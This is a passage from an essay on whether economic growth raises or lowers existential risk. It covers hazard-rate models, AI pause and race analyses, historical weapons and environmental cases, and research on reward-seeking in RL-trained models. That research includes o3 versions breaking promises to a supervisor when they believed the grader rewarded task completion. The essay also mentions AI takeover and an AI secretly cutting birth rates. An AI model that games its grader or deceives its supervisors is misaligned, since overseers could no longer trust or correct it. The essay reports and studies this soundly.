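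| 0 to 40 | 0.1% | 40 years × 0.001 = 0.04 | 20 years × 0.001 = 0.02 |
| 40 to 80 | 0.5% | 40 years × 0.005 = 0.20 | 20 years × 0.005 = 0.10 |
| 80 to 100 | 0.1% | 20 years × 0.001 = 0.02 | 10 years × 0.001 = 0.01 |
| **Total** | | **0.26** | **0.13** |

The chance of a catastrophe is 12% on the faster path and 23% on the slower one, because the faster path leaves the most dangerous levels much sooner. It also reaches them sooner, after 20 years instead of 40, and for the next 20 years its hazard rate is five times as high as on the slower path. People alive at the time might well believe that the faster path was more dangerous.

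Stopping growth is the worst choice in this model. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

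All this assumes that the danger eventually ends. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain however fast progress is, though faster progress could make it happen sooner.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting the danger to end is that people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and have a lot to lose by dying. They should therefore give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. The hazard rate would first rise, as dangerous technologies arrive, and then fall. This is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a similar idea about pollution. (Pollution itself doesn't always follow the curve, as the mixed evidence on decoupling shows.)

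In this version of the model, A is also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky product. The hazard rate is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where α measures how much danger new technology adds and β how well sacrifices reduce it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was and use the other half of their capacity for safety, the hazard rate becomes 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of what it was.

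In this model, an imaginary planner chooses x to give people the best lives over time, caring less about the distant future. The choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption quadruples, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much when γ is 1 and a sixteenth as much when γ is 2. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in the model only if γ is above 1, and most economists' estimates suggest that it is.

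The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is now 0.1% a year and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. A sudden leap in technology equal to ten years of progress would raise this by only about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose many of the simulation's numbers for illustration, so the results are not a forecast.

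An earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper made the hazard rate depend on consumption. According to *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, this was a serious weakness because the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection.

"Growth" in this model means better technology, which is not quite what post-growth economists reject. In the long run of the simulation, technology improves by 2% a year, but the planner lets consumption grow by only 0.8%, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year. If society kept inventing but held consumption constant and used every improvement for safety, the hazard rate would fall by 2% a year, so society would be safer than under the planner's choice.

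Degrowth does worse if it also holds back technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention degrowth only for the case where sacrifices reduce risk so little that consumption would have to shrink to nothing to avoid a catastrophe. They call this "the destruction of civilization by other means", and no supporter of degrowth proposes anything like it.

The same reasoning about wealth can support slower growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how a society will "pivot to safety" as it gets richer, accepting slower growth for a better chance of survival. The paper presents this as a reason to take seriously giving safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal, though it also discusses the case for acceleration.

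### When faster growth raises the risk

*Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original model, includes the natural objection that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard rate should drop close to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. This objection is about transition risk, the danger of developing something new, as in the first test of an untried technology. State risk is the danger of living with what already exists, such as nuclear arsenals.

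Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by making the hazard rate proportional to v^ζ, where v is again the speed of progress. The time humanity spends at each level is proportional to 1/v, so the cumulative risk is proportional to

v^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, so the speed of invention doesn't affect the cumulative risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative risk. Risk could rise with speed in this way if inventions arrive faster than anyone can test them.

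The two kinds of risk pull in opposite directions. Suppose that at today's speed a certain stretch of technology carries a state risk of 0.02 and a transition risk of 0.08, and that ζ is 2 for the transition risk:

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of today's | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Half of today's | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Today's | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
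| Twice today's | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Here the safest choice is to go half as fast, but if the two starting risks were swapped, it would be to go twice as fast. In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can also be an upper limit when risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, so growth can be too fast even in the paper that makes the best case for it.

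Faster growth is less dangerous if a planner responds to transition risk by buying more safety. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration after safety spending has begun would raise the cumulative risk only if ζ were above 5. This result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses, which protects against every laboratory in the area, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself.

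Acceleration can also raise the risk if it doesn't speed up everything equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time, regardless of technology. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate still falls, but so slowly that a catastrophe is eventually certain. Laws and international treaties may also improve mainly with time, since faster computers do little to speed up negotiations, and investment in AI speeds up AI much more than lawmaking.

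Finally, the government may set bad policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slower growth would lower the risk if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Growth could be worth having even if it does raise the risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. (Jones describes the risk figure as "completely made up".) People should go on using this AI until

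v(c) = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. (This v has nothing to do with speed.) Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. On the right-hand side, 10% divided by 1% is 10. They should therefore start using the AI, but stop once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

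How long this takes depends on γ:

- **γ = 1.** Economists call this case log utility. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v(c) rises with the logarithm of consumption. To go from 6 to 10, consumption has to rise e⁴ times, or about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way.
- **γ = 2.** Now v(c) = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when c is 1.57. People should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.
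- **γ = 3.** They should stop after 2.4 years and a 2% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so people should never start, for any of these values of γ.

Jones also calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction that would be worth accepting for a powerful AI, assuming that without the AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

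| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small existential risk, because there is a limit to how much anyone can benefit from consumption. The benefit of living longer has no such limit, and people might accept considerable risk for an AI that halved the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Medical progress is therefore a much better reason to develop AI quickly than higher consumption is.

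In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering only people who are alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, though, developers should build the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, a strategy that Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

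Jones and Bostrom don't show that growth makes AI safer. Someone could agree with both and still think an economy built around growth raises the chance of extinction, just as a patient can choose surgery knowing it is dangerous.

### A planner who would pay almost anything

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) are much more cautious than Jones. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with faster growth in a world where AI has taken over all the important decisions. In their main case, the faster growth reaches 30% a year, γ is 1.5, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner would then accept the faster growth only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%.

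Much of this caution comes from a single assumption, inferred here from the results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. When γ is 1.5, this means they already have more than 99% of all the wellbeing that consumption could ever bring, so growth can add almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. The 0.28% limit is therefore probably much too strict.

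Growiec and Prettner's estimate of the value of safety uses log utility, which is more favorable to growth. In their scenario, AI has taken over and there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction. If that doesn't happen, there is a 1% chance that the AI's goals are faulty and cannot be corrected, which leads to extinction fifty years later. To remove both risks, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. If growth is 30% and the future is discounted by 3% a year, the planner would give up about 25%.

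They argue that this should persuade even sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. But the planner is paying to remove a risk of about 2% that arises only if AI takes over. In their illustration of LeCun's view, there is a 50% chance that such powerful AI arrives and then a 1% chance that it takes over, which makes the total risk about 0.01%. A planner who believed this would pay far less today.

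Jones (2025) makes a simpler argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, this is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. In Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

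One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Spending has risen since then, but the gap is so large that present policy clearly differs from the planner's.

### Whether AI is a state risk or a transition risk

AI carries both kinds of risk. A model already in use could do serious harm on any day (state risk), and training a stronger one creates a system whose behaviour nobody knows yet (transition risk). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that faces both, and assumes that the danger is split equally between them, since nobody has measured the split. Slowing down by itself makes matters worse, because it increases the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. But it also gives safety researchers more time, and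 what they learn makes every later model safer.

In Gan's example, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but other forecasters put the danger far lower. Three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest. At the start, the state risk is 0.24% a month, while the cumulative risk still to come is 1.39. An early pause therefore lowers the total risk if each month of safety research removes more than about 0.2% of the later danger, which is the first figure divided by the second. Gan estimates from the group's judgments that each month removes 8.3%.

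The 0.2% threshold stays the same if AI is much less dangerous overall, because both figures shrink together. So an early pause looks good in this model even if safety research is far less productive than Gan assumes. This result depends on researchers being able to make progress while AI development is paused. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model they can't, because safety depends only on the level of technology. How much they can learn during a pause may also depend on when it happens, since Amodei thinks researchers can learn far more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023.

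A pause also leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative hazard rate of 0.1% a year, delaying all technology by a year adds about 0.1 percentage points to existential risk. If a year of safety work reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, the delay would prevent about ten times as much risk as it caused. It would increase overall risk only if the safety work reduced that chance by less than about 0.1 percentage points.

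### Who plays the planner

No real decision-maker weighs everyone's consumption against everyone's survival, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner does. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks or feel forced to by their rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, while a planner would count both losses.

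Governments can do part of the planner's job, and the laws in California and the European Union are a start. Voters in a rich democracy who fear extinction may well demand stricter laws. This is the most plausible way for the Kuznets curve to work in practice, and it requires only a government that gets stricter as the country gets richer, not a perfect planner.

Rivalry could prevent growth from lowering existential risk. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less, but their governments may not value power any less. The United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer after 1950 and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and fell mainly because the Cold War ended. Companies may behave similarly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model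 in which giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can either raise or lower the risk of doom. In the model, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

Dependence on growth could also prevent a country from slowing down for the sake of safety. In the simulation, the planner eventually lets consumption grow by 0.8% a year when 2% is possible. A government that relies on 2% growth to control its debts and keep people employed would find that hard to accept. Some of the sacrifice would be less painful because spending on safety counts towards GDP and creates jobs, but a ban on a profitable technology does neither. A country could therefore become rich enough to want more safety and still be unable to slow down, which is close to what critics of growth fear.

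### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists believe that fast, market-led technological progress is the safest course, and that attempts to slow it are the real danger. The movement began on social media in 2022, and the investor Marc Andreessen set out similar ideas in a 2023 manifesto.

People who favour faster AI development have welcomed Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses it to present faster development as "the solution to AI risk", and 2PM concludes from it that, for business, risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Aschenbrenner had already summed up the point in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* as "growth that leads to safety".

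But the model doesn't support the part about markets. In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and they cite Andreessen's manifesto as a text that might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety. Markets reward companies for avoiding faults that customers notice, but offer little reward for preventing extinction, because a company can't charge everyone on Earth for that protection. If people left safety entirely to the market and gave up almost no consumption for it, x would stay close to 1. The hazard rate in the Kuznets model would then rise with every new technology, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

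## Whether the cause is growth, profit, rivalry or the technology itself

Effective accelerationists trust markets to develop technology safely, and critics of growth mostly don't. Governments have built extremely dangerous technology with hardly any market involved, and these cases help to separate the possible causes of danger. The method is to ask what would change if one factor were removed and the others stayed the same.

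This method can mislead when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose that impatient investors and a close rival would each be enough to make a company release a model too early. Removing either one alone wouldn't prevent the early release, so each would look harmless. A case of danger without profit therefore shows that danger doesn't require profit, but not that profit adds no danger. Similarly, smoking causes most cases of lung cancer, even though some people who never smoked get the disease.

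### Two weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no investors and nothing to sell. The United States government spent about $2 billion on it and employed some 130,000 people at the peak. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, to avoid accusations of profiting from war.

The physicists who urged the US government to start the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German effort never came close, but the belief in a race was enough to start the project. When Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he left. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work went on after Germany surrendered, though the war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue.

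The project's record on safety was mixed. Physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. But the army didn't warn or evacuate people living near the first test in New Mexico, partly to maintain secrecy, and fallout landed on their farms.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had even less to do with markets. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its work on them through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979, a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

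A private company that caused such a leak might have faced lawsuits, journalists and frightened customers. The Soviet plant faced none of these, so the lack of a market removed some reasons for caution as well as the profit motive. Secrecy was probably the bigger problem, but a state laboratory can usually keep secrets more easily than a company that has to sell something.

Both countries wanted their economies to grow, so growth was in the background of both cases. But it is a poor explanation for either programme, because germ weapons did not raise anyone's standard of living and took scientists away from civilian work.

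### The Aral Sea

The most useful case of environmental harm is the Aral Sea in Central Asia, once the world's fourth-largest lake. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that fed it, mainly to irrigate cotton. By 2007 the lake had shrunk to about a tenth of its original area. The fishing industry collapsed, and winds blew salt and pesticides from the dry lake bed over nearby towns.

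The planners expected the lake to shrink, and some argued that the cotton was worth more than the fish. No private owner made money from the diversion, and no cotton companies were competing. Environmental ruin on this scale can therefore happen without private ownership or competition between companies.

The Soviet case doesn't count against blaming growth, because farms had to meet rising output targets. The targets covered cotton but not the health of the lake. Critics of growth would predict this, and it also shows the problem with rewarding whatever is easy to measure. Local officials in Uzbekistan responded to the targets by reporting enormous amounts of cotton that did not exist.

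However, an economy can ruin a lake without growing. A lake with no outlet settles at the size where evaporation, less rainfall, equals the inflow from rivers. If farms take four fifths of the river water every year, the lake shrinks to roughly a fifth of its area, even if they never take more. Growth explains how irrigation reached that level, but a steady-state economy that stopped growing only after reaching it would also have shrunk the lake.

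The Aral Sea's partial recovery complicates the argument against growth. In 2005 Kazakhstan, whose economy was growing by about 9% a year, finished a dam with World Bank help to keep water in the northern part of the lake. The water rose, and fish returned. A country can evidently repair some of this damage while its economy grows, if its government decides to.

The two Soviet cases also overlapped on an island in the Aral Sea, where the Soviet army had tested biological weapons and buried anthrax. As the lake dried up, the island joined the mainland, and in 2002 an American team had to destroy the remaining spores.

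### Rivalry between the United States and China

American and Chinese official documents combine the goals of economic growth and national power. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and says the winner will gain economic and military benefits. A month later, China's State Council set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030.

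In November 2026, Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay by 青原 (2026) on the dangers of AI. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") finds signs that the most advanced models are escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival.

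The essay attributes the lack of cooperation to geopolitics, in particular to repeated export controls by "individual countries", which clearly means the United States. It says mistrust between the great powers makes it harder to limit military AI or to assess risks together. It does not present growth as the cause. It describes AI as a source of new productive forces and criticizes the fact that poor countries get too little of it.

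*Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the blogger jacquesthibs, points out that the Qiushi essay does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, published a follow-up, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). It calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, but also for governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Chinese officials seem to want both safety and growth, as American officials do.

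The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs reports, although the Chinese record gives little detail. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself completely.

It is hard to say how much of this rivalry is about security and how much is about money. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. Commerce seems to matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear race, since neither side in the Cold War would have sold the other enriched uranium for a share of the revenue. Commerce also made the rivalry milder in this case, at least for now.

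States are also becoming more involved. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the state of AI, describes American plans for leading AI companies to place about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. If such plans succeed, a race between companies will be harder to tell from a race between states.

Rivalry between companies and rivalry between governments could each keep the race going without the other. If OpenAI and its American rivals became public laboratories with no need for profit, both governments would still fear falling behind. If the two governments trusted each other completely, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers.

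Critics of growth could answer that state rivalry is itself a product of the economy. Pueyo argues that globalisation is reducing governments to competitors in a world market. This fits the competition for data centres and chip factories, but it doesn't fit the Manhattan Project well. States also fought over territory and prestige for thousands of years before anyone measured GDP.

### Whether a country without growth would leave the race

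A country can give up growth and still compete with its rivals. North Korea's economy shrank severely during the 1990s, when a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, yet the government tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. North Korea never gave up growth as a goal, and it is nothing like the democratic societies that supporters of degrowth want. But its example shows that a government can continue an arms race with a small, shrinking economy if it is willing to impose the hardship on its people.

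A post-growth country that wanted to stay in the race would fall behind at a speed that depends on how fast its rivals grow. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one stops growing while the other keeps growing and spends 2% of its output on AI every year. The table shows what share of its output the country that stopped growing would have to spend after twenty years to match its rival's AI spending.

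| Rival's yearly growth | Rival's economy after 20 years | Share of output needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 times as large | 3.6% |
| 10% | 6.7 times as large | 13% |
| 30% | 190 times as large | 380%, which is impossible |

At ordinary growth rates, the country could keep up for decades if its people accepted the cost, but not if AI made its rival's economy grow explosively. The argument that a country must grow to remain secure is therefore weak at 3% growth and very strong at 30%, so people who expect explosive growth have much more reason to fear leaving the race.

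Many supporters of post-growth would rather leave. The effect on everyone else would depend on which country left. OpenAI paused a large computing project in north-east England in April 2026 because of high electricity prices and regulation, as 周 reports, but there is little reason to think this slowed the company's research, since developers can usually build elsewhere. But a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting these machines, every leading AI developer would eventually be affected.

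If the United States left the AI race, China might slow down or take the lead. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, discusses this in 澎湃新闻's interview *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). He thinks that if one side refuses all limits, other countries have little reason to slow down alone. He wants China and the United States to agree first on what nobody should do, starting with ways to detect and respond to safety incidents.

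Biological weapons offer a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union did not follow when the United States gave up its offensive programme. After President Nixon ended that programme in 1969, Soviet officials suspected a trick, and their own programme grew. However, the United States does not seem to have lost much by this, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up the AI race would be in a similar position only if it could defend itself without the most advanced AI, and people disagree sharply about whether it could.

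### Misaligned goals that come from training

The technical argument against blaming the economy is that an AI system can acquire bad goals during training regardless of who trains it or why. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt at a task and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score. Developers want the model to do the task well, but it may instead learn to aim for whatever the grader scores highly, which researchers call reward-seeking.

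Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like a well-aligned one as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. They proceeded as follows:

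1. They made two copies of a saved version.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A model that cared about its developers' wishes would keep the promise more often when they wanted it kept, and a reward-seeker would keep it more often when the grader rewarded honesty. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference, in the direction expected of a reward-seeker, grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

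Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When two of these other parties conflicted, the models' choices changed much less. This makes it unlikely that training had just made them more suggestible.

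The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo's developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, which allows the two to be compared. The commercial model and Olmo differ in size and in how much reinforcement learning they went through, and either difference could explain why only the commercial one sought reward. Olmo also comes from a non-profit institute, so a critic of growth might attribute the contrast to commercial development instead.

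One explanation for reward-seeking resembles natural selection. In its simplest form, the share of attempts in which a model thinks about its grader changes in each round of training by

p × (1 − p) × Δ

where p is the present share and Δ measures how much more reward those attempts earn than the others. If p starts at one in a thousand and Δ is 0.1, the habit takes about 70 rounds to reach half of all attempts. If thinking about the grader earns no extra reward, Δ is zero and the habit doesn't spread.

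*Physics of RL*, an article that develops a model of this kind, adds that skills and habits can carry over from one task to another. Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task has a million attempts in which to improve. If the developer spreads them evenly over a thousand different tasks, a trick that works on only one of them has just a thousand. But the habit of asking what the grader will check is useful on almost every task, so it can improve over nearly all the attempts. More varied training should therefore make reward-seeking more likely, provided the habit carries over and gives the model an advantage. The article describes some of its assumptions as "strong and unrealistic".

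Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes such reasoning more rigorous. It introduces a mathematical framework that divides the change in how common a trait is into the contributions of separate training pressures. The researchers tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They want to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

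These equations have no term for GDP, profit or ownership, so a ministry in a post-growth country that used the same grader on the same tasks should expect the same result. Pueyo's argument about selection among companies is similar, but that selection acts on different things from the selection inside training, and reforming it would not by itself change what happens in training.

### How commercial demand shapes training

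Supporters of the economic argument can reply that somebody decides what to train, how quickly and for what purpose. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents on about a million different environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), and that large runs use more than 10,000 chips for weeks. Overall, reinforcement learning now takes more computing than the initial training on text.

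Commercial demand helps explain the scale of this expansion. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an industry newsletter, lists the automation of workers among the expansion's themes. A company that wants to sell an AI worker for every office has to train it on bookkeeping, scheduling, programming and much else. If the theory is right, that variety encourages reward-seeking, so demand from business would contribute to a technical fault that nobody wants. An all-purpose assistant for an army would also need varied training, but a hospital system that only read X-rays would not.

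The economy also influences what graders reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a formal model of learning in which an agent's behaviour in each situation gradually comes to match how often people reward completing the task there. If people reward completing it 90% of the time and holding back the other 10%, the agent ends up completing the task 90% of the time. When a test environment scores only the task, selection favours agents that care about nothing else, whatever aims their designers gave them. The mechanism is the same in every economy, but employers who punish delay more than dishonesty will get different agents from employers who do the opposite.

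The technical and economic explanations are therefore compatible, and the danger often can't be meaningfully divided between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training produces a dangerously misaligned model 10% of the time, that tests miss the problem half the time, and that companies put 80% of the models that pass into positions where they could cause a disaster. The risk is 10% × 50% × 80%, or 4%.

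| Change | New risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods cut bad training results from 10% to 2% | 0.8% | 3.2 points |
| Less rivalry allows longer tests, which miss 20% | 1.6% | 2.4 points |
| Weaker commercial demand halves risky use to 40% | 2.0% | 2.0 points |

The three reductions add up to 7.6 points, although the whole risk is only 4, because the causes multiply one another. Each can therefore be responsible for most of the risk at the same time. A technical fix that brought the first figure close to zero would also make the other two matter very little for this kind of risk. Economic reform would still leave some risk as long as anyone used such models.

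### Which harms need which causes

Some harms would mostly disappear if growth were no longer a goal, while others would hardly change. The answers in this table are judgments based on the evidence so far, and several are uncertain.

| Harm | Without the aim of growth | Without competition |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage from very fast growth in output | Mostly disappears | Remains if a planner sets rising targets |
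| Governments that won't slow AI because of debts and jobs | Mostly disappears if they also stop depending on growth | Remains |
| Safety tests cut short to beat a rival | Remains | Disappears, though other reasons for haste do not |
| Organisations replacing people to keep up with others | Remains | Becomes much slower |
| Flattery and false claims that win an audience | Remains | Becomes weaker |
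| Income shifting from workers to owners | Remains | Remains |
| Reward-seeking | Remains | Remains |
| Deliberate use of AI to kill | Remains | Becomes rarer |

The shift of income from workers to owners depends mainly on who owns the machines. O'Neill and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Soviet history supports his view on this point. The Soviet Union pursued growth as eagerly as any capitalist country, but its factories kept more workers than they needed, and it had almost no open unemployment. Its workers were still poorer than those in the West, partly because the factories were inefficient.

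People can kill deliberately without economic growth or rivalry as the cause. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people, motivated more by its beliefs about the end of the world than by economics. A small group with a capable AI model could do more harm than the cult did. Growth makes such models cheaper and more common, so more people could misuse them, but a single powerful model that anyone can download would be enough to make such an attack possible.

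The second row of the table may matter more than the first for the worst risks, because a government that depends on growth may be unable to deal with dangers that growth did not cause. An agreement between the United States and China to slow down would address their rivalry and give researchers more time to study reward-seeking. Both governments would find it much easier to sign if their budgets, pensions and jobs could survive a few years without the growth they expect from AI.

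## Proposals to change the goals, ownership and governance of AI

An agreement to slow AI development would give researchers more time, but AI companies would keep the same goals, products and owners. O'Neill and colleagues want to change those too, and recommend that developers aim for "enough", favour tools over independent agents, and stop working for profit-seeking shareholders. A country could adopt most of these ideas without giving up economic growth.

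### Aiming for enough

Satisficing means meeting several thresholds well enough rather than maximising a single quantity. O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut. It has a social floor of minimum standards in areas such as health, education and income, and an ecological ceiling set by the planetary boundaries.

As a scorecard, the Doughnut includes outcomes that GDP leaves out. O'Neill and colleagues sketch a future in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but damages employment, equality and social cohesion. Land conversion and nutrient pollution ease, while climate change and water use get worse. In this framework, better health can't cancel out worse inequality. But the Doughnut doesn't rank failures, and a government needs a way to choose when every available policy misses some threshold. This is the usual situation,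 because no country has yet met all the social thresholds while staying within its share of the planetary boundaries.

O'Neill and colleagues also imagine giving an AI system the task of "getting us into the Doughnut". They find it harder to picture a disaster like the paperclip maximiser with this goal than with maximising GDP. Such a disaster is still possible, because most of the social thresholds are shares of the population, such as the share of people with enough food, and fewer people use fewer resources. A powerful system could therefore meet every threshold by secretly lowering the birth rate until few people were left.

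Seeking only "enough" doesn't prevent extreme plans, as Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out. The reason depends on how a programmer defines "enough":

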